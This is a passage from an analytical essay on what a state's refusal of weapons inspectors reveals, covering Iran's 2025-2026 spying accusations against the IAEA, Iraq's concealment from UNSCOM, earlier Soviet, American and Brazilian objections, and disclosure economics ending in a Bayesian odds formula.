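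All three outlets are Israeli and had reason to play down the documents. Still, their descriptions are specific and consistent, and none of the papers they describe is an Iranian letter to the agency or a list of scientists, the two things the Fars source had promised. Iran could strengthen its case a good deal by publishing one of its own letters with evidence that the copy came from an Israeli file. It may be holding such letters back to protect a source in Israel, though it had already boasted about the operation. Even a genuine letter would not show how Israel had obtained it. An agency official might have handed it over, but Israel could also have hacked a server in Vienna or Tehran, or received a copy from another government.

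Information has certainly flowed the other way, from Israel to the agency. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and gave the IAEA documents from it in the middle of that year. The agency was slow to act on them at first, but under Grossi it pressed Iran to explain nuclear material found at Turquzabad and to answer questions about two other sites, Varamin and Marivan. Grossi has said the agency checked the Israeli documents itself.

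Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, complained in 2025 that inspectors at Turquzabad had pointed a laser at one wall and then another, and had gone straight to a particular spot to take samples. He concluded that whoever had contaminated the spot had also given them its coordinates. Inspectors with a good tip would behave this way, so his account suggests that they had one, but it is not evidence that anyone planted the uranium. Iran has some reason to object to the use of such tips, because when the agency reports what it found, Israel learns whether its information was correct. UNMOVIC tried to deny governments this feedback in Iraq, but an agency that reports its findings to its members cannot withhold it entirely.

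### The claim about chips in shoes

In July 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chair of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that Iran had discovered "suspicious espionage chips" in the shoes of IAEA inspectors visiting nuclear sites. Kayhan, a newspaper affiliated with the Supreme Leader, repeated the claim and urged Iran to blind "the eyes of Mossad and the CIA". Iran International's *'IAEA is eye of Mossad and CIA,' Supreme Leader's daily says* (2025) reports both statements but includes no photograph or technical description of a chip and no reply from the agency.

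Nabavian's accusation is conceivable, since UNSCOM's inspectors carried hidden recorders into Iraqi buildings with their chairman's approval. But it should be the easiest of Iran's accusations to prove, because a country that finds a spying device on a visitor can keep it, take it apart in front of foreign experts and show what it records and where it sends the data. A chip alone would not be proof, because manufacturers put anti-theft tags and step counters in ordinary shoes. Nabavian's statement deserves little weight until Iran shows a device.

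### Inspection findings and the choice of targets

Iran's parliament accused the agency of giving the United States and Israel intelligence that helped them attack nuclear facilities, key personnel and other sensitive sites during the twelve-day war of June 2025. Mohammad Eslami, who now runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave an example that November. According to Sputnik's *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025), he said the first nuclear site Israel hit was a plant making fuel for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had known about it.

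Eslami's argument works only if Israel had no other way to find the plant. Iranians built and ran it, and Israel had already shown in 2018 that it could get agents into a guarded archive in Iran. The parliament's accusation is also hard to apply to the new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe that the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. But the agency told its members in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If that is true, the agency could not have given the location to Israel.

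In November 2026 Iran made a more careful argument in a statement to member states. It said there was no solid guarantee that information from inspections would not be used for further attacks. It added that the United States would inevitably see such information as a member of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35-country body that oversees the agency. The statement, which the Jerusalem Post quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

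Much of this is true. The agency's confidential reports on Iran get leaked, and Reuters, Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press have each described one they had seen. In March 2026, with Iran at war, Grossi said publicly that the agency believed a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels at Isfahan. The United States and Israel had already bombed those tunnels in 2025, so he probably told them little that was new, but after new inspections he would have fresher information to report. An offer of $20 million could also tempt an individual inspector, even if the agency as a whole is honest.

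But the argument has limits. The reports that reach journalists mostly contain quantities of uranium and the names of known plants, and bombing a plant requires more precise details. Inspectors do collect such details, but nobody has shown that the agency gave them to the Board or to any government. The reward suggests that Washington still lacks information it wants, but inspectors are now shut out, so the reward doesn't show what Washington learned before the war.

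Iranian officials often combine this complaint with two others unrelated to spying. The first is that the agency gave the attackers a pretext. On 31 May 2025 it issued a damning report, which led its Board to declare Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, the day before Israel attacked. Grossi has said he stands by the report and denied that it gave diplomatic cover for military action, according to Ynetnews' *Iran cuts off IAEA access as tensions over bombed nuclear sites deepen*. The second complaint is that Grossi failed to protect or defend Iran. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/1301* (2025) contains a letter, written on the day the war began, in which Iran told him he had ignored repeated warnings about Israeli threats to its facilities.

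In 2026 the timing of an agency report again looked bad. On 27 February the agency reported activity at the bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, and said it could not confirm the purpose without access. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. But Newsday reported that American warships and aircraft had already gathered in the region while the United States and Iran negotiated in Geneva, so the agency's report can hardly have prompted the attack.

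### The 2025 law and the loss of access

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency a day after the June 2025 ceasefire, by 221 votes to none with one abstention, according to Iran International. The law stopped inspections, new cameras and reporting. Inspections can resume only if the Supreme National Security Council, the country's highest security body, approves. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, listed three conditions for renewed cooperation: physical security for nuclear sites, respect for what Iran considers its right to enrich uranium, and an end to resolutions it regards as political. Parliament had accused the agency of passing on intelligence, but none of these conditions is a safeguard against spying. The analyst called the law partly a calculated gambit to change the terms on which Iran deals with the agency.

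At the end of June the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, dismissed Grossi's request to visit the bombed sites, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran hardens stance against IAEA and its chief*. The inspectors flew home to Vienna on 4 July. The Stimson Center's analyst wrote that Iran expelled them, while Grossi said they had left after the law barred cooperation.

Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a process for returning to the bombed sites. Later that month the United Nations restored sanctions it had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. By 12 November Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. When the Board passed another resolution that month, Araghchi notified the agency that the agreement was terminated, according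 to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 made it even harder for inspectors to return. News agencies disagree about how much it damaged the nuclear programme. Agence France-Presse, in Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, reported that bombs had hit nuclear sites repeatedly in both wars. Reuters wrote in November that there had been no major strikes on them since 2025.

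In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 22 June the American vice president, JD Vance, announced after talks in Switzerland that Iran would let inspectors return. Iran's foreign ministry contradicted him the next day, at least about the bombed sites, as Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Bars UN Nuclear Inspectors From Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported. Grossi also expected a visit, but Iran said it could happen only after a final deal, according to WNYC's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*.

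The Board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any action there, voted against. President Masoud Pezeshkian said two weeks later that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October Grossi told the Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported.

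Iran was still restricting access at the end of November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry spokesman, said on 15 November that cooperation would not improve while the situation persisted, but that Iran would honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long as it remained a member, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported on 30 November that Eslami had again turned the inspectors down.

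### Whether danger explains the refusal

Iran's main public reason for refusing access in 2026 has been that inspections are impossible under attack. Eslami said in August that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) reported that in September Iran called the expectation of normal inspections "irrational". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argued in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, had made the same argument in June, saying that nobody could bomb inspected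 facilities, destroy the safety that inspections need, and then hold the consequences against Iran.

The agency has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. But the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November that Grossi had repeatedly said there was no current technical reason inspectors could not reach the sites, and that the inspectors had long been ready to go. The four governments called Iran's position a "stonewalling strategy". Two of them had reason to play down the danger, because the United States had helped to cause it and Britain was its close ally. Grossi's assessment carries more weight, since he would be sending his own staff.

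Danger to inspectors also cannot explain everything Iran has withheld. The agency has asked for an updated account of the enriched uranium and for the location and design of the new plant at Isfahan. Iran could provide this information in writing without putting any inspectors at risk. In September 2025, Iran said its atomic energy organisation was still assessing whether the uranium was accessible. That might have justified a delay at first, but it is a poor excuse more than a year later.

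Fear of being targeted explains the silence better. A government that expects more air raids has reason not to report where its most valuable uranium is, though a government diverting the uranium to a weapon would behave the same way. Iran's offers to accept verification after a deal suggest that it is also using access as a bargaining chip. The offers are consistent with a fear of attack too, because an agreement that ended the war would remove much of the danger. They fit less well with a belief that the inspectors are spies, since a deal with Washington would not change who worked for the agency.

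### Why the agency calls lost access a proliferation concern

Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. If Iran's stock were enriched further, it could be enough for as many as ten weapons. Inspectors last saw the stock on 10 June 2025.

Inspectors measure material once, put it under seal or camera, and on later visits check that the seals and recordings are intact rather than weighing every container again. This lets them keep relying on the first measurement, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. By November 2025 it had lost that continuity for the material at the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025). Inspectors would now have to find the uranium and measure it again. If some were missing, they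 would have to work out whether bombs had buried or scattered it or someone had taken it away. Further delay makes it easier to move material unseen and harder to reconstruct what happened.

The agency calls its lack of information and access "a matter of serious proliferation concern" because it cannot assure other countries that the uranium is still in peaceful use. This claim is narrower than an accusation that Iran is building a bomb. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported in September that Grossi's inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months. The agency's concern would be justified even if every Iranian fear about spying were correct, because the uranium would still be unaccounted for.

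### How the proof compares with Iraq's

Iran's evidence that inspectors spied is much weaker than Iraq's. American officials confirmed the radio interceptions in Iraq, and even the less certain report of hidden antennas was based on American officials and documents. Iran has supported its accusations against the IAEA with an anonymous intelligence source, politicians' statements and documents that do not contain what its officials said they contained. No inspector has come forward to support the charge, and neither Israel nor the United States has admitted to such spying.

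This does not clear the agency. UNSCOM's chairmen said they had known nothing about the antennas, and Grossi could likewise deny collusion sincerely but be wrong about a staff member or a piece of equipment. He would be just as unlikely to know if the agency had been hacked. The files that might settle the question are in Israeli and American archives, and the *Post* published its reports on UNSCOM only because insiders talked. Iran may also have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing its own spies.

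However, Iran would have more to lose than most countries if inspectors leaked information. Israel and the United States have attacked it twice since June 2025, both times during negotiations, and killed nuclear scientists in the first war. Iran could reasonably fear that its enemies would use inspection findings against it, even if it cannot prove that they have done so before. The public evidence also does not show where the uranium is, or whether Iran is hiding it from bombers or from inspectors.

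## What earlier refusals turned out to protect

Many of Iraq's files on its dealings with inspectors are open, unlike Iran's. American forces captured the Iraqi files in the 2003 invasion, along with Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers, and interrogators questioned the officials who had run the concealment. This evidence suggests that until 1995 Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to hide banned weapons programmes and their records. After that, it was mostly protecting Saddam's safety, ordinary military secrets and the records of programmes it had already ended. The evidence on other countries is thinner, and several of them were objecting to proposed inspections rather than turning away inspectors who had a right to enter.

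### What Iraq hid until 1995

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had at first declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes, and nothing of its biological weapons or its work on a nuclear bomb. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's military industry until he defected, organised the hiding with Saddam's son Qusay. Weapons factories handed their technical documents to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. Security men loaded some of the nuclear papers into a railway carriage and shuttled it between Baghdad and western Iraq. Guardsmen drove steel and aluminium for uranium centrifuges around the country in civilian trucks. In 1991 inspectors often named a site a day in advance, so Iraq could empty it and put everything back after they left.

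In July 1991, when the inspections proved more thorough than he had expected, Saddam ordered Kamel to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq also destroyed most of the records, so it could not later prove what it had done. UNSCOM (1998) reported that Iraq had then made its account harder to verify by planting, moving and removing pieces of destroyed weapons at some of the sites, and that at least three banned missiles had survived the summer of 1991. Some other Iraqi accounts turned out to be correct.

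Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge work, hid its laboratory at Rashdiya by having the building stripped, the topsoil dug out and an exact replica put up without detectable traces of uranium. At first he assumed that Saddam meant to restart the programme. By 1993 he had concluded that, because inspectors had already removed the machinery, the deceptions had become more a reaction to foreign pressure than a way to preserve anything.

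Anyone who took an Iraqi refusal as a sign of guilt in 1991 would have been right. In September of that year, Iraqi guards tried to stop inspectors from leaving a building with documents that described Iraq's work on a nuclear weapon.

### What Iraq protected after 1995

When Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq had to guess what he would reveal. Guardsmen spent nearly two days burning the hidden documents and had destroyed about a quarter of them when someone thought of blaming Kamel for hiding them. They drove the rest to his chicken farm, where officials invited the inspectors to find them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look old.

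Once UNSCOM had proof that the security services had run the concealment, it began asking to enter their offices, Saddam's palaces and the barracks of his guards. One explanation for the confrontations that followed is that Iraq was shielding the organisations that kept Saddam alive and in power. Former officials gave the Survey Group a good deal of evidence for this. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization said that Qusay had told staff to hide Saddam's orders, war plans, staff lists, financial data and anything about Saddam's family. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors left. Another officer said the hidden papers also included documents about prisoners and human rights abuses. The minister for military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, told his managers to hide illicit purchases of conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and the former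 Yugoslavia.

Iraqi officials also feared spies in private. The Iraqi Intelligence Service believed that all foreigners were either spying on Saddam's security or looking for military secrets, according to the Survey Group. It had specific grounds for a belief that a counter-intelligence service might hold anywhere. Iraq listened to telephone calls and obtained faxes that the inspectors thought were secure, and it knew by early 1998 at the latest that UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence.

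Many of these witnesses were prisoners and had an interest in making the concealment sound innocent. Their accounts are still fairly credible, because they were specific about what left the buildings and because the Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of banned weapons in 2003. The group did not rule out that a few weapons of no military significance had survived.

But Iraq was still hiding things that the inspectors were entitled to see. In July 1998 a team at the air force headquarters found a document that listed how many chemical weapons Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials snatched it back. UNSCOM wanted the figures to help check whether Iraq had accounted for all its chemical munitions. Husam Muhammad Amin, who ran Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, said the leadership feared that Iran would use such papers to claim compensation. Saddam then set up a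 committee to purge records of past weapons programmes from the factories. Officials thought some financial papers were too valuable to destroy, but locked them away because they considered them too controversial to declare.

"Compliant refusal" only partly fits Iraq in the late 1990s. Iraq had got rid of its weapons, as the Security Council had demanded, but it did not give inspectors the free access or the full account of its past weapons programs that it also owed them.

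### The refusal at the ruling party's office

On 9 December 1998, a week before the American and British bombing, Iraqi officials stopped inspectors from entering the headquarters of the ruling Baath Party in Baghdad. They demanded a written list of what the team was looking for, as IPS's *Iraq Again Obstructs UN Arms Inspectors* (1998) reported. According to Deseret News' *Baath Party offices stay closed to U.N. inspectors* (1998), the party's chief in Baghdad, Latif Nsayyif Jassim, told journalists the next day that the office was private property used for political work and that the inspectors would find nothing relevant inside. The Independent also carried the Iraqi news agency's account of the visit, so there is little doubt that the refusal happened.

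An unnamed former high-ranking official gave the Iraq Survey Group a different reason. He said that Saddam was convinced the inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. When they came to a party headquarters in late 1998, Saddam ordered his officials to keep them out so that they could not learn where he was, "not because he had something to hide". The Intercept wrote that Saddam was in the building when the inspectors arrived, but the Survey Group's report does not say that.

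The evidence for this motive therefore comes from one anonymous witness. The motive is still plausible, because the bombing a week later hit places where Saddam's guards lived and worked. Jassim's public explanation is weak evidence against it, since an official concealing Saddam's movements could hardly have said so. A host that refuses access to protect a secret may have to give a false or weak reason, which makes an innocent refusal look more suspicious.

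President Clinton cited this refusal among his justifications for the bombing, according to The Intercept. A Pentagon photograph reproduced in Pike (1998), *Operation DESERT FOX*, shows bomb damage to the party's Baghdad headquarters. The office that Jassim defended may have been elsewhere. It was in a two-storey stucco building in the Adhamiya district, marked only by a party emblem over the door.

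### Competing explanations of Iraq's behaviour

The best-known explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to think he might still have weapons. Saddam himself told an FBI agent in June 2004 that he had misled inspectors partly because he feared Iran, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Charles Duelfer, the former UNSCOM deputy who led the Survey Group when it reported, also said that Saddam wanted the world to believe he had more than he did, according to PBS (2004). CBS News gave the same account twenty years after the invasion.

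The captured files offer surprisingly little support for the theory that Saddam was bluffing about his weapons. Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* notes that a CIA retrospective found no evidence of "a concerted effort to maintain the illusion" for local adversaries. Saddam did let his own generals think he had weapons in reserve, and they were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that he had none. He may well have disliked proving to Iran that he was weak, but that would not explain why his guards took staff lists and family papers out of particular offices.

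Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly instead ask why Iraq did not clear its name by admitting everything. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that each new admission made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to do what they wanted. Officials who had spent years hiding documents feared that disclosing them would anger Saddam, even when they had permission.

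The Survey Group described several incidents that fit this. A court sentenced the brigadier who had failed to hide the air force document to between five and ten years in prison, which his colleagues probably took as a warning. In 1997 Huwaysh made his staff sign statements that they held no documents on banned weapons, on pain of death. Employees handed over rooms full of paper, but anyone who found another file at home afterwards would have had good reason to burn it. Huwaysh's organisation also deceived Iraq's own monitoring directorate about equipment it was buying. If Iraqi officials were hiding things from one another, an inspector could easily have mistaken the resulting confusion for a coordinated plan.

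Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts more of the blame on the governments applying the pressure. A threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by giving in. A government that makes its threats more convincing can make its promise not to punish a target that gives in less convincing, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A target may also fear that its concessions will reveal new offences and lead to further demands.

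Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, follows this fear through the recordings. In August 1991 Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In May 1995 his advisers debated how much to confess about biological weapons. Kamel recommended not disclosing that Iraq had put the agents into weapons, and in July Iraq admitted to a biological programme but denied having done so. Kamel defected the following month. Within a week Amin had listed what Kamel knew and what Iraq had not yet declared, and Iraq then admitted all of it. Pauly takes this as evidence that Iraq confessed what it thought its opponents already knew and hid the rest.

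The defection is a useful test because it changed what Iraq expected outsiders to know without changing its weapons. Iraq's admissions did not help it. They revealed more extensive biological weapons work than the UN had suspected, and inspectors became more demanding. By 1996 Saddam was telling his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or without them. In 1997 Madeleine Albright publicly refused to lift sanctions in return for disarmament, which tended to confirm his view.

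Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement for too much of the failure. He finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. He finds some support for the argument that Iraq resisted because inspections threatened Saddam's rule, though mostly for the later 1990s and especially after 1998.

These explanations can largely be reconciled. Despair over sanctions explains well why Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998 and halted the rest of UNSCOM's work at the end of October. The Survey Group thought this breakdown would probably have come whether or not Iraq still had weapons. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's science advisers, said Iraq lost faith in June 1998, when news leaked that laboratories working for UNSCOM had found traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi warheads. Later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. But despair over sanctions does not explain why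 Iraq let inspectors into some buildings but not others. The best available explanation for that is fear for Saddam's security.

### How the CIA misread the signs

In January 2006 the CIA completed *Misreading Intentions*, a review of its own mistakes, which it released six years later with much of the text blacked out. In passages quoted by TIME, the agency concluded that Iraq had made "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness after Kamel's defection. Analysts missed the change and took the new disclosures as further proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. Iraq had a long record of cheating until it was caught and then retreating, so analysts found it hard to take any new statement at face value.

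This mistake was understandable. According to passages quoted by the National Security Archive, Iraq's outward behaviour had changed only slightly, and analysts spent too little time considering that what it said by the end of 1995 might be mostly true. They were looking for weapons and thought less about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

In February 2003, shortly before the war, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the UN an intercepted conversation in which one Republican Guard commander told another to remove mentions of nerve agents wherever they came up. Powell presented this as obstruction. *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, in Arms Control Today, describes a Pentagon study of Iraqi records that found he was wrong. Iraq was by then trying to cooperate, and military units were clearing out leftovers from the old programmes. Iraq was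 also moving air defence equipment to protect it from cruise missiles. Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, told interrogators that the committee in charge had never imagined the moves would look suspicious.

The CIA had a reason to stress how deceptive Iraq had been, because it made the agency's own failure look more excusable. But the review is mostly critical of the agency's analysts, and the Survey Group's interviews support the review's account of Iraq.

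Inspectors would still have had something to find after 1998, even though Iraq had not kept them out to protect an existing arsenal. While they were away, Iraq repaired solid-fuel missile production equipment that UNSCOM had disabled. It also built 76 missiles of a type that had flown 183 kilometres in tests, above the 150-kilometre limit. Several of Saddam's closest officials told the Survey Group that he meant to resume banned programmes once sanctions ended.

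### Soviet objections to test-ban inspections

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the Soviet government had long complained that inspectors would be spies. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

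No ban existed yet, so the Soviet Union was not hiding a violation of one. In memoirs he dictated in retirement, Khrushchev said he had not wanted inspectors travelling around the country because they would have discovered how weak it was, and the United States might then have been tempted to attack. This is probably true, even though politicians' memoirs are often self-serving, because it was an awkward admission for a man who had boasted about his missiles. American satellites had already revealed much of the weakness by 1963, so he may have been protecting less than he thought.

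Khrushchev may have had other motives too. Weapons designers in the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep testing underground, and both countries did so for decades. Khrushchev did offer three inspections, so he was evidently willing to accept a small risk of espionage.

### American limits on inspection

The United States had similar worries about hosting inspectors. In 1987 it proposed that inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles be allowed to go anywhere at any time. When Moscow said it was willing, Washington had second thoughts, because the armed services, intelligence agencies and defence contractors realised that Soviet inspectors could ask to enter their most secret sites, including many that had nothing to do with these missiles. The treaty as signed mostly confined inspectors to places each side had listed and to the gates of one missile factory in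 each country.

This is one of the clearest cases of an innocent motive. American officials were fairly open about their reasons at the time, and nobody has since found missiles that the United States hid to evade the treaty. The refusal also makes the original proposal look less serious, since some of its supporters may have been counting on the Soviets to reject it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow its members to refuse a challenge inspection, but the 1998 American law that implements it lets the president deny any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Supporters wanted to protect military and commercial secrets. No president is known to have used the power, so there is no refusal to examine. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023 under international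 inspection, so the law was probably not a cover for keeping them. Other governments that want to refuse an inspection can still cite the law as an example.

The biological weapons protocol is a harder case. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have added inspections to the treaty banning these weapons. Its negotiators argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The drug industry had warned about trade secrets for years. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, and argues that the technology made agreement difficult because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

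Six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed some of the defensive research. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy. American officials said the work was legal because its purpose was to understand a threat. Some arms control experts replied that the treaty bans building a germ bomb for any reason.

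The projects confirm that inspectors could have come across real secrets. They do not show that these secrets were the main reason for the rejection, because the officials had several other reasons and the companies' objections were much older. They also do not show that the United States was complying with the treaty, which depends on how one reads it. An inspection might have exposed work that the US government considered lawful but another government would have called a violation.

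### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil put up panels to stop IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant at Resende. It said its navy had developed an unusually efficient design, which it did not want competitors to copy. Other governments had some reason to be suspicious, because the centrifuges had come out of a secret nuclear programme that Brazil's armed forces ran in the 1970s and 1980s.

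Brazil and the agency reached a compromise by the end of that year. The centrifuges stayed hidden, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them and check the uranium that went in and came out. This was an early form of managed access at an enrichment plant. The agency needed to know whether Brazil was diverting uranium or enriching it too far, and it could find that out without seeing how the machines worked.

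Some outside analysts suspected that the panels hid a borrowed design rather than a Brazilian invention, and that the machines might resemble those of Urenco, a European enrichment company. This question remains open, largely because the panels kept the machines out of view. Whether Brazil was hiding weapons work is a more important question, and the evidence on it is better. The agency has not reported any diversion of declared uranium in Brazil in the two decades since, and no sign of a weapons programme at Resende has emerged. However, Brazil has not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, so the agency can say less about undeclared activities there than it can in many other countries.

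### Why these cases do not give a rate

The cases above cannot show what share of refusals come from states hiding a violation, though that share would be useful to know.

These cases are known only because outsiders found out what was being protected. They learned what Iraq was protecting because its government fell, and what American biologists were doing because officials talked to journalists. The list would omit a country that refused inspectors and successfully hid a weapon, as well as one that refused for innocent reasons and never convinced anyone. The known cases cannot show which of these groups is larger.

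It is also unclear what to count. Iraq turned inspectors away many times between 1991 and 1998. If each refusal is a separate case, Iraq outweighs every other country and the result depends on how many of its refusals came before 1995. If they are all one case, Iraq has to be counted as both guilty and innocent. Most of the American and Soviet objections concerned rules still under negotiation, and bargaining over future inspections is different from locking out a team with a legal right to enter.

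Better archives would help only to a limited extent. Pauly counted at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and he studied four of the target countries closely. It is harder to compile a list of refusals, because inspectors and hosts settle many of them quietly. The known cases show that states sometimes refuse inspectors when they have no banned weapons to hide, but we can't tell from them whether this accounts for a tenth of refusals or most of them.

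## What a refusal reveals when inspection is costly to a compliant state

Past refusals don't show how often compliant states refuse, so an outsider judging a new refusal has to ask who would have had reason to refuse. Economists studied a similar problem in the early 1980s, when they asked what a buyer should conclude if a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses not to. They first concluded that the product must be bad, but this holds only if proof costs the seller nothing. Inspection can expose a compliant state's secrets, which gives it a reason to refuse and makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation. How much weaker depends on how often compliant states and violators each refuse.

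### When silence gives a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can print a minimum on the label or print nothing. He cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold him to the label. If he promises at least six apples, buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they infer that a box with no label is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way will state the true number. Economists call this result unravelling.

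Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman conceals only very unfavourable data. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything. The proof requires that communication is free and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

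If arms inspections met these conditions, only violators would refuse them, so outsiders could safely presume that a state refusing inspection was guilty.

Real inspections often fail to meet the conditions even when no one fears espionage. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has proof, but Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons records in 1991 and could not have fully proved its case even by giving inspectors full access. Inspectors also may not know what a host is withholding. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes that states without a treaty prove their compliance unilaterally, through open data and widely available monitoring tools. This approach has the same problem, because a state that volunteers evidence chooses what to show, and outsiders may learn little about the places it leaves out.

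### What a cost of disclosure changes

Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 article by Verrecchia study sellers who have to pay to disclose. To illustrate with Grossman's apples and invented prices, suppose an apple is worth $1, labelling a box costs $10, and a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. A seller with 20 apples gets $10 after paying for the label. If everyone with 20 or fewer leaves their box unlabelled, those boxes hold 10 apples on average, so buyers will also pay $10 for one. Sellers with more than 20 apples therefore label their boxes and the rest do not. Buyers still expect an unlabelled box to hold fewer apples than average, but they no longer assume that it is empty. If a label cost $50, no seller would gain by using one, and buyers would learn nothing from a missing label.

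Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society, though he cautioned that this seemed to depend on his assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods, which arms inspectors can't assume about the states they inspect.

For a state facing inspection, the main danger is that an adversary will obtain its secrets. The expected loss, L, is the chance of this happening multiplied by the damage it would do. The penalty for refusing, P, includes only the sanctions, suspicion or military action that the state would avoid by accepting. A compliant state refuses if L is greater than P. By 1997 Iraq's leaders had good reason to think that sanctions would continue whatever they did, so P was small and even a modest risk of losing secrets could justify a refusal.

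A violator has the same secrets to lose and may also be caught. If inspectors would catch it with probability d, and being caught would do it harm C, it refuses when L + dC is greater than P. The term dC is the only difference from a compliant state's calculation, so if inspectors have little chance of finding a violation, or if nobody punishes violations, violators and compliant states will refuse about equally often.

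The penalty, P, also depends on how outsiders interpret refusals. If they presume guilt, P rises, and compliant states with less valuable secrets start to accept inspections. The presumption then becomes more accurate, but the compliant states that still refuse are the ones with the most to lose from spying, and they suffer the harsher penalty.

### How much a refusal should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

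odds of violation after a refusal = odds before × (share of violators that refuse ÷ share of compliant states that refuse)

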